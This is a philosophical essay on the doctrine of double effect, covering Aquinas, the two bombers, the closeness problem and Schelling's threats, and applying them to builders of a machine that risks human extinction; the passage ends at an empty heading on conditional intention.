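# Intending versus foreseeing extinction risk under the doctrine of double effect

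## What double effect is and why absolutists need it

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts with both good and bad results. Under it, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect, for a proportionate reason, even though it would be wrong to intend that same harm. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine for cases such as killing in self-defence, and philosophers of many persuasions have since debated it in relation to war and medicine.

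Double effect also bears on acts that might kill everyone. Absolutists who hold that one may never kill innocent people, however much good would come of it, must decide whether one may do something that will probably turn out well but has a small chance of killing every human being. A ban on even a single killing does not obviously forbid risking eight billion lives, because risking a life may not be the same as killing, and people take small risks with the lives of others whenever they drive. The question is most pressing today for developers of advanced AI, though the ideas for answering it are much older than AI.

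Those ideas start from the difference between an end, a means and a side effect. An end is what the agent acts for. A means is something she brings about because it serves her end. Both are *intended*. Any other result of the act is a side effect, and if she expects it, or thinks it possible, it is *merely foreseen*. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), reproduces an illustration from Cardinal Cajetan, a theologian of the early sixteenth century. A doctor intends the patient's health and the potion or diet that will bring it about. He knows the medicine will also leave the patient weak, but he does not intend the weakness. Joseph Boyle, a modern Catholic philosopher whose definitions Gould quotes in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, draws the line there because a side effect contributes nothing to what the agent is trying to do.

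An *absolute prohibition* is a ban on a kind of act that no amount of good can override, and an absolutist is someone who accepts at least one. The central example in Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) is murder, by which he means the deliberate killing of harmless people. His absolutist still cares about consequences, and tries to do as much good as she can without committing murder. But she may not commit one murder to stop ten others, as she could if she saw murder as merely the worst of the bad things to be minimized. Nagel writes that she has to avoid murder at all costs, which is different from having to prevent it at all costs.

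*Extinction risk* is any probability above zero that an act leads to the death of all humans, whether that probability is one in two or one in a billion.

### Aquinas on self-defence

Histories of the doctrine usually begin with a few paragraphs by Thomas Aquinas from the thirteenth century. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas held that it is never lawful to kill the innocent, and that a private person may not intend to kill even an attacker. Yet people sometimes kill in self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Augustine had already concluded that private killing in self-defence is wrong.

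Aquinas got round this by arguing that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, and that the agent's intention determines what moral kind of act it is. A man who kills his attacker while intending only to save his own life is therefore acting in defence and not committing murder.

Aquinas limited this permission from the start. A man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his purpose is good. In the next article, Aquinas added that someone who kills by accident while doing something lawful is still guilty if he did not take due care, so lack of intent was never a complete defence. Aquinas's rule on self-defence is still official Catholic teaching, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes it.

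Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas had the modern doctrine in mind. Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that by "intend" Aquinas meant only the ultimate end. On that reading, a defender may choose the attacker's death as a means to safety, so long as he does not want it for its own sake. The modern doctrine rules out choosing the death as a means. Mangan's best reply is that, in the same article of the *Summa*, Aquinas allows a soldier or an officer of the law to *intend* to kill for the common good. Such a killing is plainly a means, so "intend" must cover means too. Mangan concedes that the text is not entirely clear. The dispute matters little for the modern doctrine, since Cajetan was already reading the passage in the modern way. He also seems to have been the first to extend the idea to the death of innocent people.

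### The four conditions and the two bombers

For about three centuries after Cajetan, theologians mostly applied the principle case by case. General statements of it became standard only in the nineteenth century. Mangan's version of 1949 is the one that later writers cite most readily. A person may do something that she foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four things are true together:

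1. The act, taken in itself, is good or at least neutral.
2. She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. She has a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave in proportion to it.

The standard illustration of double effect compares two bombers, and *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) still opens with it. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that civilians living nearby will die. A terror bomber sets out to kill civilians in order to demoralize the survivors and make their government surrender. Gould makes the two cases more alike by having both men attack the same site. In this version, the same civilians die, both men are certain beforehand that they will, and both want to end the war.

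The tactical bomber can meet all the conditions. Attacking a military target in a just war is legitimate. He intends to destroy the factory but does not intend the deaths, which do not help him destroy it or benefit him in any other way. He may therefore go ahead if destroying this factory is worth that many lives.

The terror bomber fails at an earlier step. His ultimate aim may be as good as the other bomber's, but he means to achieve it by killing civilians. He therefore intends a forbidden harm and produces the good result by means of the bad one. Mangan notes that the conditions on intention and on means overlap, since if one may not intend an evil even as a means, one certainly may not intend it as the final goal. Theologians kept the two conditions separate because an agent can go wrong in either way. For example, a pilot who bombs a factory partly because he enjoys the thought of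 dead civilians has a bad aim even if their deaths play no part in winning the war.

### Three conditions without weighing, and one with it

All four conditions must be met, but only the last depends on how much good and harm the act would do. An act that fails because of its own nature, the agent's intention or the means is forbidden however great its benefits. Mangan quotes the Jesuit textbook writer Gury, whose manual first appeared in 1850, as saying that one may never do even a slight evil for the sake of good, and so may not tell a lie to save a man's life.

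Nagel explains the thought behind this well. Many people feel that a government debating whether to massacre a village is wrong to consider it at all, even if it calculates the consequences correctly. If a certain kind of act is ruled out, facts about what will happen if we refrain cannot show that it would be permissible.

So a terror raid fails even if it would shorten a war and save a million people, because the doctrine forbids intending civilian deaths whatever the benefit. A tactical raid that destroys one lorry and kills a thousand civilians as a side effect also fails, because destroying a lorry is not a proportionate reason for a thousand deaths. The absolutist condemns both raids, but she could have accepted the tactical one if its target had been important enough.

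A harm is therefore not permitted merely because it is foreseen rather than intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the opposite view first among common misreadings of the doctrine. People hear that a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain while foreseeing that it may hasten death, and they conclude that this is permissible simply because the doctor does not intend the death. (The encyclopedia adds that, on the medical evidence, properly dosed opioids rarely hasten death, so the example is flawed.) But a doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones would not intend the death either, and nobody thinks he may do that. The whole situation helps justify the deathbed dose, since the patient is dying anyway, is in great pain and agrees to the treatment.

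An agent also needs more than a good enough reason. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s entry *Double Effect, Principle of* includes the requirement that he get the good effect without the bad one if he can, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer has added that he must accept some burden or danger to himself in order to reduce the harm. Gould still thinks the doctrine is too permissive. That complaint is serious, but it differs from the mistaken complaint that the doctrine excuses whatever an agent did not mean to do.

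### Why an absolutist cannot do without the distinction

A simpler rule would forbid causing the death of an innocent person, whether intended or not, and would seem to give more weight to life.

One trouble is how much it would forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what would go: killing an attacker in self-defence, throwing oneself on a grenade to shield others, risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and any military operation that endangers bystanders. An absolutist could accept some of this. Pacifists already give up war, defensive war included. It is much harder to accept that a surgeon does something absolutely forbidden whenever a patient might not wake up. (Whether double effect is the right explanation of why surgeons may operate is another matter. The encyclopedia has its doubts, because the surgeon imposes the risk on purpose.)

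A worse problem is that the simple rule can forbid every option a person has. Nagel gives the case of a medicine too scarce to treat everyone who needs it. Someone will die, and who dies depends on how the doctor hands out the doses. If she may not do anything that results in an innocent death, then every choice is forbidden, including walking away. Nagel calls such a prohibition incoherent, and that seems right, because no one could keep it even with perfect knowledge and perfect will. A ban on *deliberately killing* does not have this defect, at least not in the same way, because one can always refrain from deliberately killing.

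The same conflict can arise with extinction. For example, an asteroid might be heading for the Earth, and the only device that could deflect it might have a small chance of making the impact worse. A rule against doing anything that could lead to everyone's death would then forbid both launching the device and deciding not to launch it. Someone facing this choice has to compare the risks, and an absolutist needs to explain why that is permissible.

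Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. She was a Catholic philosopher who had opposed Oxford's honorary degree for President Truman because of Hiroshima, and she worried that prohibitions would no longer be absolute if we were as answerable for what we foresee as for what we do. Suppose an innocent man will die unless I do something wicked. On that view, I murder him by refusing, so I can only weigh the two evils and choose the lesser. The principle of double effect lets the absolutist reply that she is no murderer if the man's death was neither her aim nor her means and her only alternative was an absolutely forbidden act.

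These arguments show that an absolutist about killing needs some line between what she does to people and what happens to them because of what she does, but they do not quite show that the line has to be double effect. Nagel preferred to leave the line rougher because he thought double effect only approximates the distinction he was after and is sometimes unclear in application. Nelson (1991), in *Conceptions of morality and the doctrine of double effect*, grants that Boyle's absolutism requires the doctrine, but he sketches a theory based on established rights that, as far as he can see, does not need it.

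For an absolutist who relies on double effect, much depends on what counts as intending, and the temptation to cheat is obvious. Anscombe thought her fellow Catholics had cheated for centuries by treating an intention as something one says to oneself before doing what one was going to do anyway. She had no patience with a bomber who destroys a city and tells himself that the deaths are accidental.

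### A version without absolute bans

One can accept the distinction and reject the absolutism. On the secular version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a justification that is good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing the same harm as a means. Intended harm is therefore harder to justify, but not always wrong. The philosopher Warren Quinn held this type of view. In *Reply to Boyle's “Who is entitled to Double Effect?”* (2012), he argues that the intended cases are worse because the agent subordinates the victim to a purpose that the victim rightly rejects or could not rightly accept. The neighbours of a bombed factory are not subordinated in this way, because the harm to them is a side effect of the attack.

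The two versions agree about the bombers when the stakes are ordinary but disagree when the stakes are enormous. If a terror raid were the only way to save a whole country, Quinn's view could permit it, but Anscombe's would not. Nagel's position is somewhere between theirs. He defends absolutism but admits that it may become impossible to stick to a prohibition when the reasons for breaking it are overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain. The survival of humanity is as weighty a reason as there could be, but predictions about extinction are rarely very certain.

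### Three builders

In a hypothetical extinction case, three people each build the same machine. Whoever builds it, the machine has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, or roughly eight million expected deaths with about eight billion people alive. Its other effects are also the same in each case. The builders differ only in what they want it for.

The healer wants to cure diseases. The successionist, who believes that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, wants that to happen and values the machine for the chance that it will kill everyone and make room for AI. The threatener wants a machine he can use to frighten his rivals, and this one is frightening because it might kill everyone.

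Someone who accepts double effect has a reason to treat the three differently, unlike someone who judges acts only by their expected results. The healer does not aim at the deaths, and they are no use to her as a means, since if everyone dies she has no one left to cure. Her project therefore passes the conditions on intention and means. It still has to pass the condition on proportion, and it is far from obvious that cures are a grave enough reason for a risk of that size. If she is acting wrongly, perhaps very wrongly, it is because the risk is too great for the good she hopes for, so a smaller risk or a greater good could change the verdict.

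The successionist intends the deaths even though they are unlikely, just as a sniper who fires from too far away is still trying to kill. He fails the condition on intention, so an absolutist can reject his act without considering how happy the machines would be afterwards. Under the secular version he can still try to justify the act, but he needs a far stronger justification than the healer does for the same risk.

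The threatener is harder to classify. He does not want anyone to die, and he would die along with everyone else. But unlike the healer, who would gladly use a safe machine if she could get one, he needs the machine to be dangerous. He intends the danger as a means, but not the deaths, and Mangan's four conditions do not settle whether intending a danger of death is close enough to intending death for the prohibition to apply.

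## Deciding whether a death is aimed at or only expected

The three builders are easy to sort because the reader knows from the story what each one wants. Real people may lie about their aims or may never have thought about them. Anyone judging them needs tests based on their plans and actions, and each of the usual tests misclassifies some cases.

The word "intention" causes confusion here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates intending to do something later, acting with a certain intention, and doing something intentionally. Double effect concerns the intention with which someone acts, which is narrower than what she does intentionally. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player tries for each target and hits the first. He hits it intentionally,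 since he was trying to and used his skill. But he cannot sensibly have intended to hit each target, because he knew he could not hit both. Similarly, a tactical bomber may kill the factory's neighbours intentionally, in the sense that he knows he is killing them, without intending their deaths.

### Two tests

The quickest test is to imagine that everything goes as the agent hoped except that nobody dies. If the plan still works, the deaths were probably not part of it. A tactical bomber's raid still succeeds if it destroys the factory and the neighbours survive, whereas a terror bomber's raid fails if his intended victims survive.

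This test goes wrong when someone relies on a death that she is not trying to bring about. The philosopher John Broome, following Frances Kamm, describes a doctor who gives a patient morphine for pain, believing that the necessary dose will kill him. She also plans to admit a new patient to his bed, the only one she will have, so that plan fails if he lives. But she is not killing him to free the bed, since she would have given him the same dose even if other beds were empty.

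We could learn more about her intention from what she does if the patient rallies. A doctor who wanted him dead would not have achieved her aim and might give him another injection, whereas this one phones other wards to look for a bed.

Bratman developed this kind of difference into a fuller test, using a version of the two bombers, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, in which a school stands beside the munitions plant. The terror bomber's targets are the children in the school, while the tactical bomber has worried a lot about them before deciding to go ahead. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* gives Bratman's three ways of telling them apart. First, the terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, such as which bombs to use and at what time of day. Second, he has to drop other plans that would get in the way, such as a troop movement that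 would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Third, if he hears in mid-air that the children have moved to a different school, he will try to take his bombs there. The tactical bomber does none of this and would welcome an evacuation.

A judge can use these marks because evidence of them appears in orders, in rejected options and in people's reactions to news. They do not show what someone would do in other circumstances. Bratman grants that the tactical bomber might well bomb a school if he had no other way to weaken the enemy, and Di Nucci thinks this makes it hard to see what is morally better about him. But the test is meant to identify the plan a person actually has, and someone who would commit murder in other circumstances has not thereby committed murder.

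### The closeness problem

Both tests fail badly in a story made famous by the philosopher Philippa Foot and quoted at length in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). A fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the others will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. Suppose they do so and then explain that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

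Foot thought this ridiculous, and surely it is. Yet the explorers pass both tests. Their plan would have worked just as well if the man had survived the blast. They also took no steps to make sure that he died, and they would not have tried to kill him afterwards if he had lived.

Foot's remedy was to count some harms as part of a person's aim because they are so close to what the person is literally aiming at. The *closeness problem* is the difficulty of saying how close a harm must be to count.

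Jonathan Bennett, a critic of double effect, imagines a terror bomber who says he needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over, and would have no complaint if they all came back to life afterwards. He therefore claims that their actual deaths are a side effect of making them look dead. As *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) points out, this threatens the standard example of an intended killing, and with it the legal distinction between the two kinds of raid. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) traces the problem to how finely we can divide up intentions. If we may divide them as finely as we like, an agent would almost never have to intend harm, and an absolute prohibition on intended killing would forbid almost nothing.

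Part of Bennett's puzzle has an easy answer, which Fitzpatrick (2006) gives in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. The bomber plans to make the civilians look dead by killing them, since he has loaded lethal bombs and has no knock-out bombs. Their deaths come earlier in the same chain of means, so he is wrong to regard them as a side effect. He would settle for a miracle, but this shows only that he does not want the deaths for their own sake.

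The bomber can reply that his means is hitting the civilians with bombs hard enough to leave them looking dead, not killing them. This is the same excuse the explorers gave, and asking "how?" does not rule it out, because the explorers do not blow the man up *by* killing him.

### Fitzpatrick's repair

Pruss (2020) compares an intention to an arrow and the forbidden effect to a target. One way to deal with closeness is to broaden the arrow, so that someone who intends one thing also counts as intending whatever is close enough to it.

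Three obvious ways of broadening the definition of an intended death fail. If a death is intended whenever the agent is certain of it, then the tactical bomber intends his neighbours' deaths too. Requiring the means to logically entail the death is too strict, because a man's being in pieces does not logically entail that he is dead. Counting a death as intended whenever using the means and killing the person are the same act is too broad. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander turns it onto a side track where it will kill one. On a widely held view, turning the trolley and killing the man are a single act under two descriptions, yet his death is a standard example of a side effect.

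Fitzpatrick looks at the relation between the results instead. The trolley's change of direction *causes* a death further down the line, which is a separate event. The destruction of the man in the cave is what his death consists in, not a separate event that causes it. Fitzpatrick calls this relation constitutive, and compares it to aiming at a spot on a target, which cannot be done without aiming at the target. On his account, an agent who intends a means also intends the harm if she knows that the means constitutes it.

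He makes an exception where the connection exists only by human convention. A teacher may know that an F makes a student ineligible for financial aid under university rules, and still intend only to give the grade the work deserves. Other people made the rule, and she can honestly say she would change it if she could.

This seems to get the explorers and Bennett's bomber right, but other cases are harder. Suppose a woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she runs, knowing that he will bleed to death the next day because there is no doctor. On this view she does not intend his death, because the cut and the death are plainly distinct events. Fitzpatrick accepts this, and adds that she may still have acted wrongly if she used more force than she needed. But between the man who explodes and the man who bleeds for a day, there must be deaths that fall on neither side. Fitzpatrick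 replies that dusk does not stop us from telling day from night. That is a fair reply, but it is less reassuring to an absolutist, for whom the permissibility of an act may depend entirely on which side a case falls.

The account also implies that some people intend deaths from which they gain nothing. A commander who flattens a district to kill one militant is destroying everyone in it, just as someone who erases a computer file erases the text inside. Fitzpatrick concludes that the commander cannot call the residents' deaths a side effect. He still thinks the commander is less bad than a terror bomber, who seeks the victims out, but an absolute prohibition on intending innocent deaths forbids both acts, whatever their difference in degree.

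Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) raises a problem for followers of Aquinas. Suppose your only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. They would like to say that you may fire it intending only to stop him. But if Bennett's bomber intends to kill people as a means of making them look dead, then you seem to intend to kill the attacker as a means of stopping him, which Aquinas did not allow private persons to do.

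### Quinn's repair, and others

Warren Quinn asked whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something that harms him, instead of whether she intends the harm itself. He defined *direct agency* as agency in which harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something in order to further her purpose through their involvement. In indirect agency, she either intends no such involvement for them or intends one that does not contribute to their harm.

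The definition covers Bennett's bomber because he needs these civilians under his bombs, whether or not he needs them dead, and the bombs kill them. It also covers the explorers, who need to do something to the man in the cave mouth that kills him. So we don't have to decide whether either death was strictly intended.

But Fischer and his colleagues point out that the definition, taken literally, covers people who do nothing very terrible. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and finds Sam sitting there. He gets rid of Sam with a made-up story about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes, wronged him slightly by lying, and contributed to his death, but he never aimed at anything evil. An obvious amendment is to require that the agent foresee the harm, which Fitzpatrick thinks Quinn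 meant all along. Another is to require that the harm come from the exact aspect of the plan that served the agent. That would excuse Jack, since Sam's absence from the library did not kill him. But as Fischer and his colleagues note, it would also excuse Bennett's bomber, who benefits only from the *appearance* of death. To avoid excusing the bomber, Quinn would have to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful part of the plan, which is the closeness problem again.

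Fitzpatrick's own counterexample is a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city because the enemy government does not know it is empty and will believe that thousands have died. At the last minute he learns that the people have returned, but he bombs the city anyway. Their presence is useless to him, so Quinn has to accept the implausible conclusion that the killing is indirect, like the killing of the factory's neighbours.

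Quinn's repair would also create a serious difficulty for an absolutist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's observation that if somebody shoved a soldier onto a grenade to save the others, we would say that this person intended the harm as a means. The same then seems true of a soldier who throws himself on the grenade, although defenders of double effect usually call his death a side effect. Quinn can reply that he meant only cases in which the agent violates someone's rights, and that a volunteer wrongs nobody. An absolutist who turns Quinn's definition into a ban, which Quinn did not do, must therefore work out who has a right to what.

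Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless surveyed the available repairs in 2015 and rejected all those that try to save the original distinction between intending and foreseeing harm. They suspect that the underlying idea that one must not aim at evil is mistaken, and they recommend a successor principle closer to Quinn's. This avoids the closeness problem by giving up what most absolutists wanted to keep. Stuchlik has argued against them. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, drops closeness altogether and appeals to our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Everybody knows, for example, that dynamiting a man counts as killing him. But people have no settled understanding of actions nobody has performed before, such as building a machine that might end the human race.

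None of these proposals has won general acceptance. In a recent paper, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, Harrison Lee argues that the strongest version of the objection is an unsolved dilemma. Fitzpatrick's account is probably the best available for someone who wants to keep an absolute prohibition on intended killing, since it still concerns intended death and gives an answer in most of the cases people care about.

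### Regret, indifference, gladness

A person can intend something she regrets. A surgeon who amputates a leg may deeply regret doing so, but she certainly means to take the leg off. Her regret shows at most that she does not want the loss for its own sake.

Whether someone is glad of a death is no better a guide to whether he intends it. Suppose three pilots fly the same raid on a factory. The first grieves for the neighbours, the second does not care about them, and the third is pleased because his landlord lives next door and will be killed. If the third pilot chose the same target, bombs and hour as the others, and would have flown the raid without the landlord there, the landlord's death is a welcome side effect. If he waited until the landlord was at home, the death was one of his aims. The indifferent pilot does not intend the deaths either, but he is a worse man than the one who grieves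 and less likely to have looked for a way to destroy the factory that was safer for the neighbours.

Kamm argued that a person can also act *because of* an effect without acting in order to produce it, and she called the resulting principle the doctrine of triple effect. In her example, a woman wants to give a party so that her friends can have fun. She would not do it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects the guests to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, which removes her objection to giving it, but making them feel indebted is not one of her goals.

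This is convincing about parties. Kamm also used it to defend turning a trolley away from five people onto a track that loops back towards them, where it will stop only because it hits one man. She says that the person at the switch turns the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him. Many people will feel that he is being used to stop the trolley, and an absolutist should be wary of a distinction that lets someone depend on a death for the success of her plan and then deny intending it. A useful test, from Bratman, is whether she would try to keep the man on the loop if he began to walk off.

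Acting because of an effect may matter in extinction cases too. Suppose someone wants cures but hesitates because a disaster would leave no one to appreciate the universe. He then becomes convinced that intelligent machines would outlive us, finds this consoling, and goes ahead. He proceeds because there would be successors, but he does nothing to make the deaths more likely and gains nothing from them. One may find his consolation chilling, but it does not amount to intending extinction.

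### Knobe's chairman

Another problem is that people's moral opinions affect how they describe such cases. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this on 78 people in a public park in Manhattan, assigning each at random to one of two stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment, which the chairman does not care about either.

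Most people who read about harm (82%) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about help (77%) said that he had *not* helped it intentionally. Yet his reason for acting, his foresight and his indifference are the same in both stories.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and does not care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave much more blame for the bad effect (4.8 on average, on a 0–6 scale) than praise for the good one (1.4). These samples are small, but *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and with people of different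 ages.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about ordinary speech but doubted that it reveals people's concept of intentional action. People may call a harm "intentional" simply to blame someone for it. And if Bratman is right, people can say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without implying that he intended the harm.

Either way, the result should worry anyone who judges executives whose projects she dislikes. If she thinks a company's work is reckless or contemptible, she will readily say that its chief executive is endangering people on purpose, and she may then easily treat the danger as his aim. Admirers of the same company can make the opposite mistake and call a real means a side effect. One check is to keep the executive's plans and remarks the same and imagine that the side effect is good. If she would no longer say that he was aiming at it,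 she had no grounds for saying that he was aiming at the bad one.

The chairman may still deserve the blame. He was told of a harm and gave it no weight. That is also a serious fault under double effect, but it falls under the proportionality condition.

### How criminal law draws the line

Criminal lawyers draw the boundary in a different place. Bentham called a result directly intended if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and *obliquely* intended if the person merely thought it likely. In modern English law, some oblique intention is enough for murder. In Woollin (1998), a man had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in a fit of temper. The House of Lords held that jurors may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. It replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the trial judge had told the jury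 that a "substantial risk" was enough.

When a death is foreseen as less than virtually certain, the usual legal category is recklessness. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The word "unjustifiable" has much the same role as the condition on proportion, since a surgeon who takes substantial risks with her patient's life is not reckless if those risks are justified.

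So a side effect foreseen as virtually certain can fall into the same legal category as an aim, but under double effect it remains a side effect. Fitzpatrick says that a tactical bomber who knows civilians will die cannot call their deaths an accident, but is still not aiming at them. The disagreement matters less for extinction, because hardly anyone who risks it thinks it virtually certain. A lawyer would ask whether the healer's one-in-a-thousand gamble was reckless, but would not need to ask this about someone who was trying to kill everyone.

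### The first two builders

The healer passes every test. If the machine turned out to be harmless, she would still get her cures and be delighted. She spends no time working out how it might kill people, and she would accept a safe version that was just as good at medicine. The problem of closeness does not arise either, because running a machine on medical problems does not constitute anybody's death. She does expose eight billion people to danger, but exposing them does not help her project. This would still be true if she were indifferent to the danger, though she would then be much less fit to be in charge of the machine.

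The successionist fails the same tests. He chose the machine for the chance that it will kill everyone, so a harmless version would be useless to him and he would turn down the engineer's offer. If people began building shelters that the machine could not reach, he would have a problem to solve.

A cleverer successionist might reply, "I want machines to have the resources, not humans to die." This resembles the explorers' excuse, but whether it is sophistry depends on how he expects the machines to get the resources.

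He may expect people to defend what they have, so that the machines must kill them before taking over. The deaths are then a means, and he has made the same mistake as Bennett's bomber, who first claimed to want only the appearance of death. Or he may want the machines to convert the planet's whole surface and everything on it into computers. On Fitzpatrick's account, that is like flattening an occupied district. Destroying the surface with the people on it constitutes destroying the people, so he cannot intend one without the other.

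But suppose the successionist wants the machines to take the farmland and the sunlight, and expects that people will starve later. Fitzpatrick gives a similar case. I need a plank that somebody is standing on, and when I pull it away he falls and hurts himself. I do not intend his injury, because losing the plank causes the fall but does not constitute it, and I would have taken the plank even if nobody had been there. Quinn's definition gives the same result, since the man's presence does not help me. If the successionist is telling the truth, he does not intend anyone's death either.

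A judge could test this by offering him a machine that gathers the same resources from uninhabited planets and leaves the Earth alone. If he accepts gladly, he probably wanted the resources. If he says that this would miss the point, because humans would still be here, then he wants them gone. Even then, he might prefer them to die out peacefully by having no more children, but the machine he chose in the story does not do that.

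Even if the successionist's reply is honest, it does not help him much. Pulling the plank away still wrongs the man standing on it, and Fitzpatrick expects the lack of intention to justify very little in such a case. The successionist may not be aiming at extinction, but he must still explain what good could justify starving everyone as a side effect.

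## When the danger itself is the agent's means

Someone who threatens people with a deadly machine does not, by the usual tests, intend anyone's death, since his plan still works if nobody dies. But his plan does require the machine to be dangerous, so he would refuse an engineer's offer to make it safe. An absolutist therefore has to decide whether intending to put people in danger of death is close enough to intending their deaths.

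For the healer, the danger is only a by-product. The same is true, on a smaller scale, for a baker who sends out a delivery van. The van slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, but that risk does not help deliver the bread. Cases are harder when someone endangers people to save them from something worse, or uses the danger to them as a means.

### Risky rescues

A parent throws her child out of an upstairs window of a burning house because the child will die in the fire but may survive the fall. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die is in much the same position. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in a 1998 discussion reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains such cases by double effect. The parent intends to save the child and merely foresees that the fall might kill it. Uniacke notes that the good and bad effects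 here are "incompatible outcomes", since the child cannot both survive and die. A tactical bomber, by contrast, both destroys the factory and kills the people living near it.

Alison McIntyre, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that the rescuer does intend to impose a risk. The surgeon chooses the operation because it carries a lower risk of death than the patient faces without it. Imposing this lower risk is how she tries to save him, so it is her means and not a side effect. McIntyre adds that this objection isn't answered by saying the surgeon isn't trying to kill her patient. That distinguishes her from a malicious surgeon who wants his patient's death for its own sake, but double effect is supposed to distinguish means from side effects.

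To see whether this amounts to an intention to harm, suppose the child has a 95% chance of dying in the fire and a 20% chance of dying from the fall. By throwing the child, the parent raises its chance of survival from 5% to 80%. The 20% risk doesn't help her save the child. If a neighbour drags a mattress under the window, she will aim for it, and her plan will work better. The threatener's plan would fail if his machine became that safe. So the parent seems to intend a dangerous act rather than the danger itself.

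McIntyre could reply that throwing a child from a high window already means putting it in danger, so the two are too close to separate. But even if we accept this, the parent intends to reduce the child's risk from 95% to 20%, which is hard to describe as harming it. McIntyre herself says that the parent doesn't intend the child to die. The objection therefore doesn't show that rescuers break an absolute prohibition on intended killing.

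McIntyre has a stronger case in doubting that double effect explains *why* the operation is permissible. The surgeon deliberately involves the patient in the operation for a purpose, and if the patient dies on the table, the operation killed him. This fits Quinn's definition of direct agency, which is supposed to be harder to justify than indirect agency. The operation is presumably permissible because it improves the patient's own prospects and he has agreed to it. Double effect shows only that the surgeon has not broken the ban on intended killing. That is all an absolutist needs it to show, though its defenders have often wanted it to show more.

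The same reasoning would cover someone who endangers everyone with an asteroid-deflection device in order to lower the danger to everyone, but not a doctor who gives one patient a dangerous drug to learn how to treat another.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Cold War strategists studied how to use danger as a tool, including on whole populations. The economist Thomas Schelling did so most openly in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling (1980) is a later edition). Nobody believes a government that threatens to start a total war over a minor offence, because it would be destroying itself too. Schelling therefore proposed threatening a *chance* of war.

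Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If I say that I will drown us both unless you row, you won't believe me. But if I rock the boat hard enough that it might tip over, you may well pick up the oars. Schelling insists that I must actually endanger the boat, because talk alone is unconvincing.

His ideal version is a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would set off a total war. He starts the box, tells the Russians the odds on each day's spin, and shows them that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. The odds have to be low because he faces the same danger. He mentions a 1% risk of disaster for each week the enemy holds out, which comes to nearly 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year, so the scheme makes sense only if the enemy can comply quickly.

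The person rocking the boat meets all of Bratman's criteria for intending the danger. He has to work out how hard to rock, he will not steer for calmer water, and if a swell steadies the boat he will rock harder. But he does not intend a drowning. If the boat starts to go over, he will throw his weight to the other side, because he needs the passenger alive to row. Fitzpatrick's account does not imply that he intends a drowning either, because being in danger of drowning does not consist in drowning, and most people who are in danger survive.

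Schelling presents the box as a purer version of the boat, but the two seem to differ in an important way. Rocking a boat makes it unstable, and people may die as a result. The maker of the box has to install something that *will* start a war if the wheel stops at the wrong number. He has to design this part, test it, and repair it if it jams, since a box that could not start a war would be no threat. He hopes the wheel never stops there, but he has arranged for millions of people to die if it does. He resembles a kidnapper who tosses a coin after resolving to shoot his hostage if it lands tails. Most of us would say that the kidnapper intends to kill the hostage if it lands tails, and leaving the shooting to a machine would not make him innocent.

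### Conditional intention

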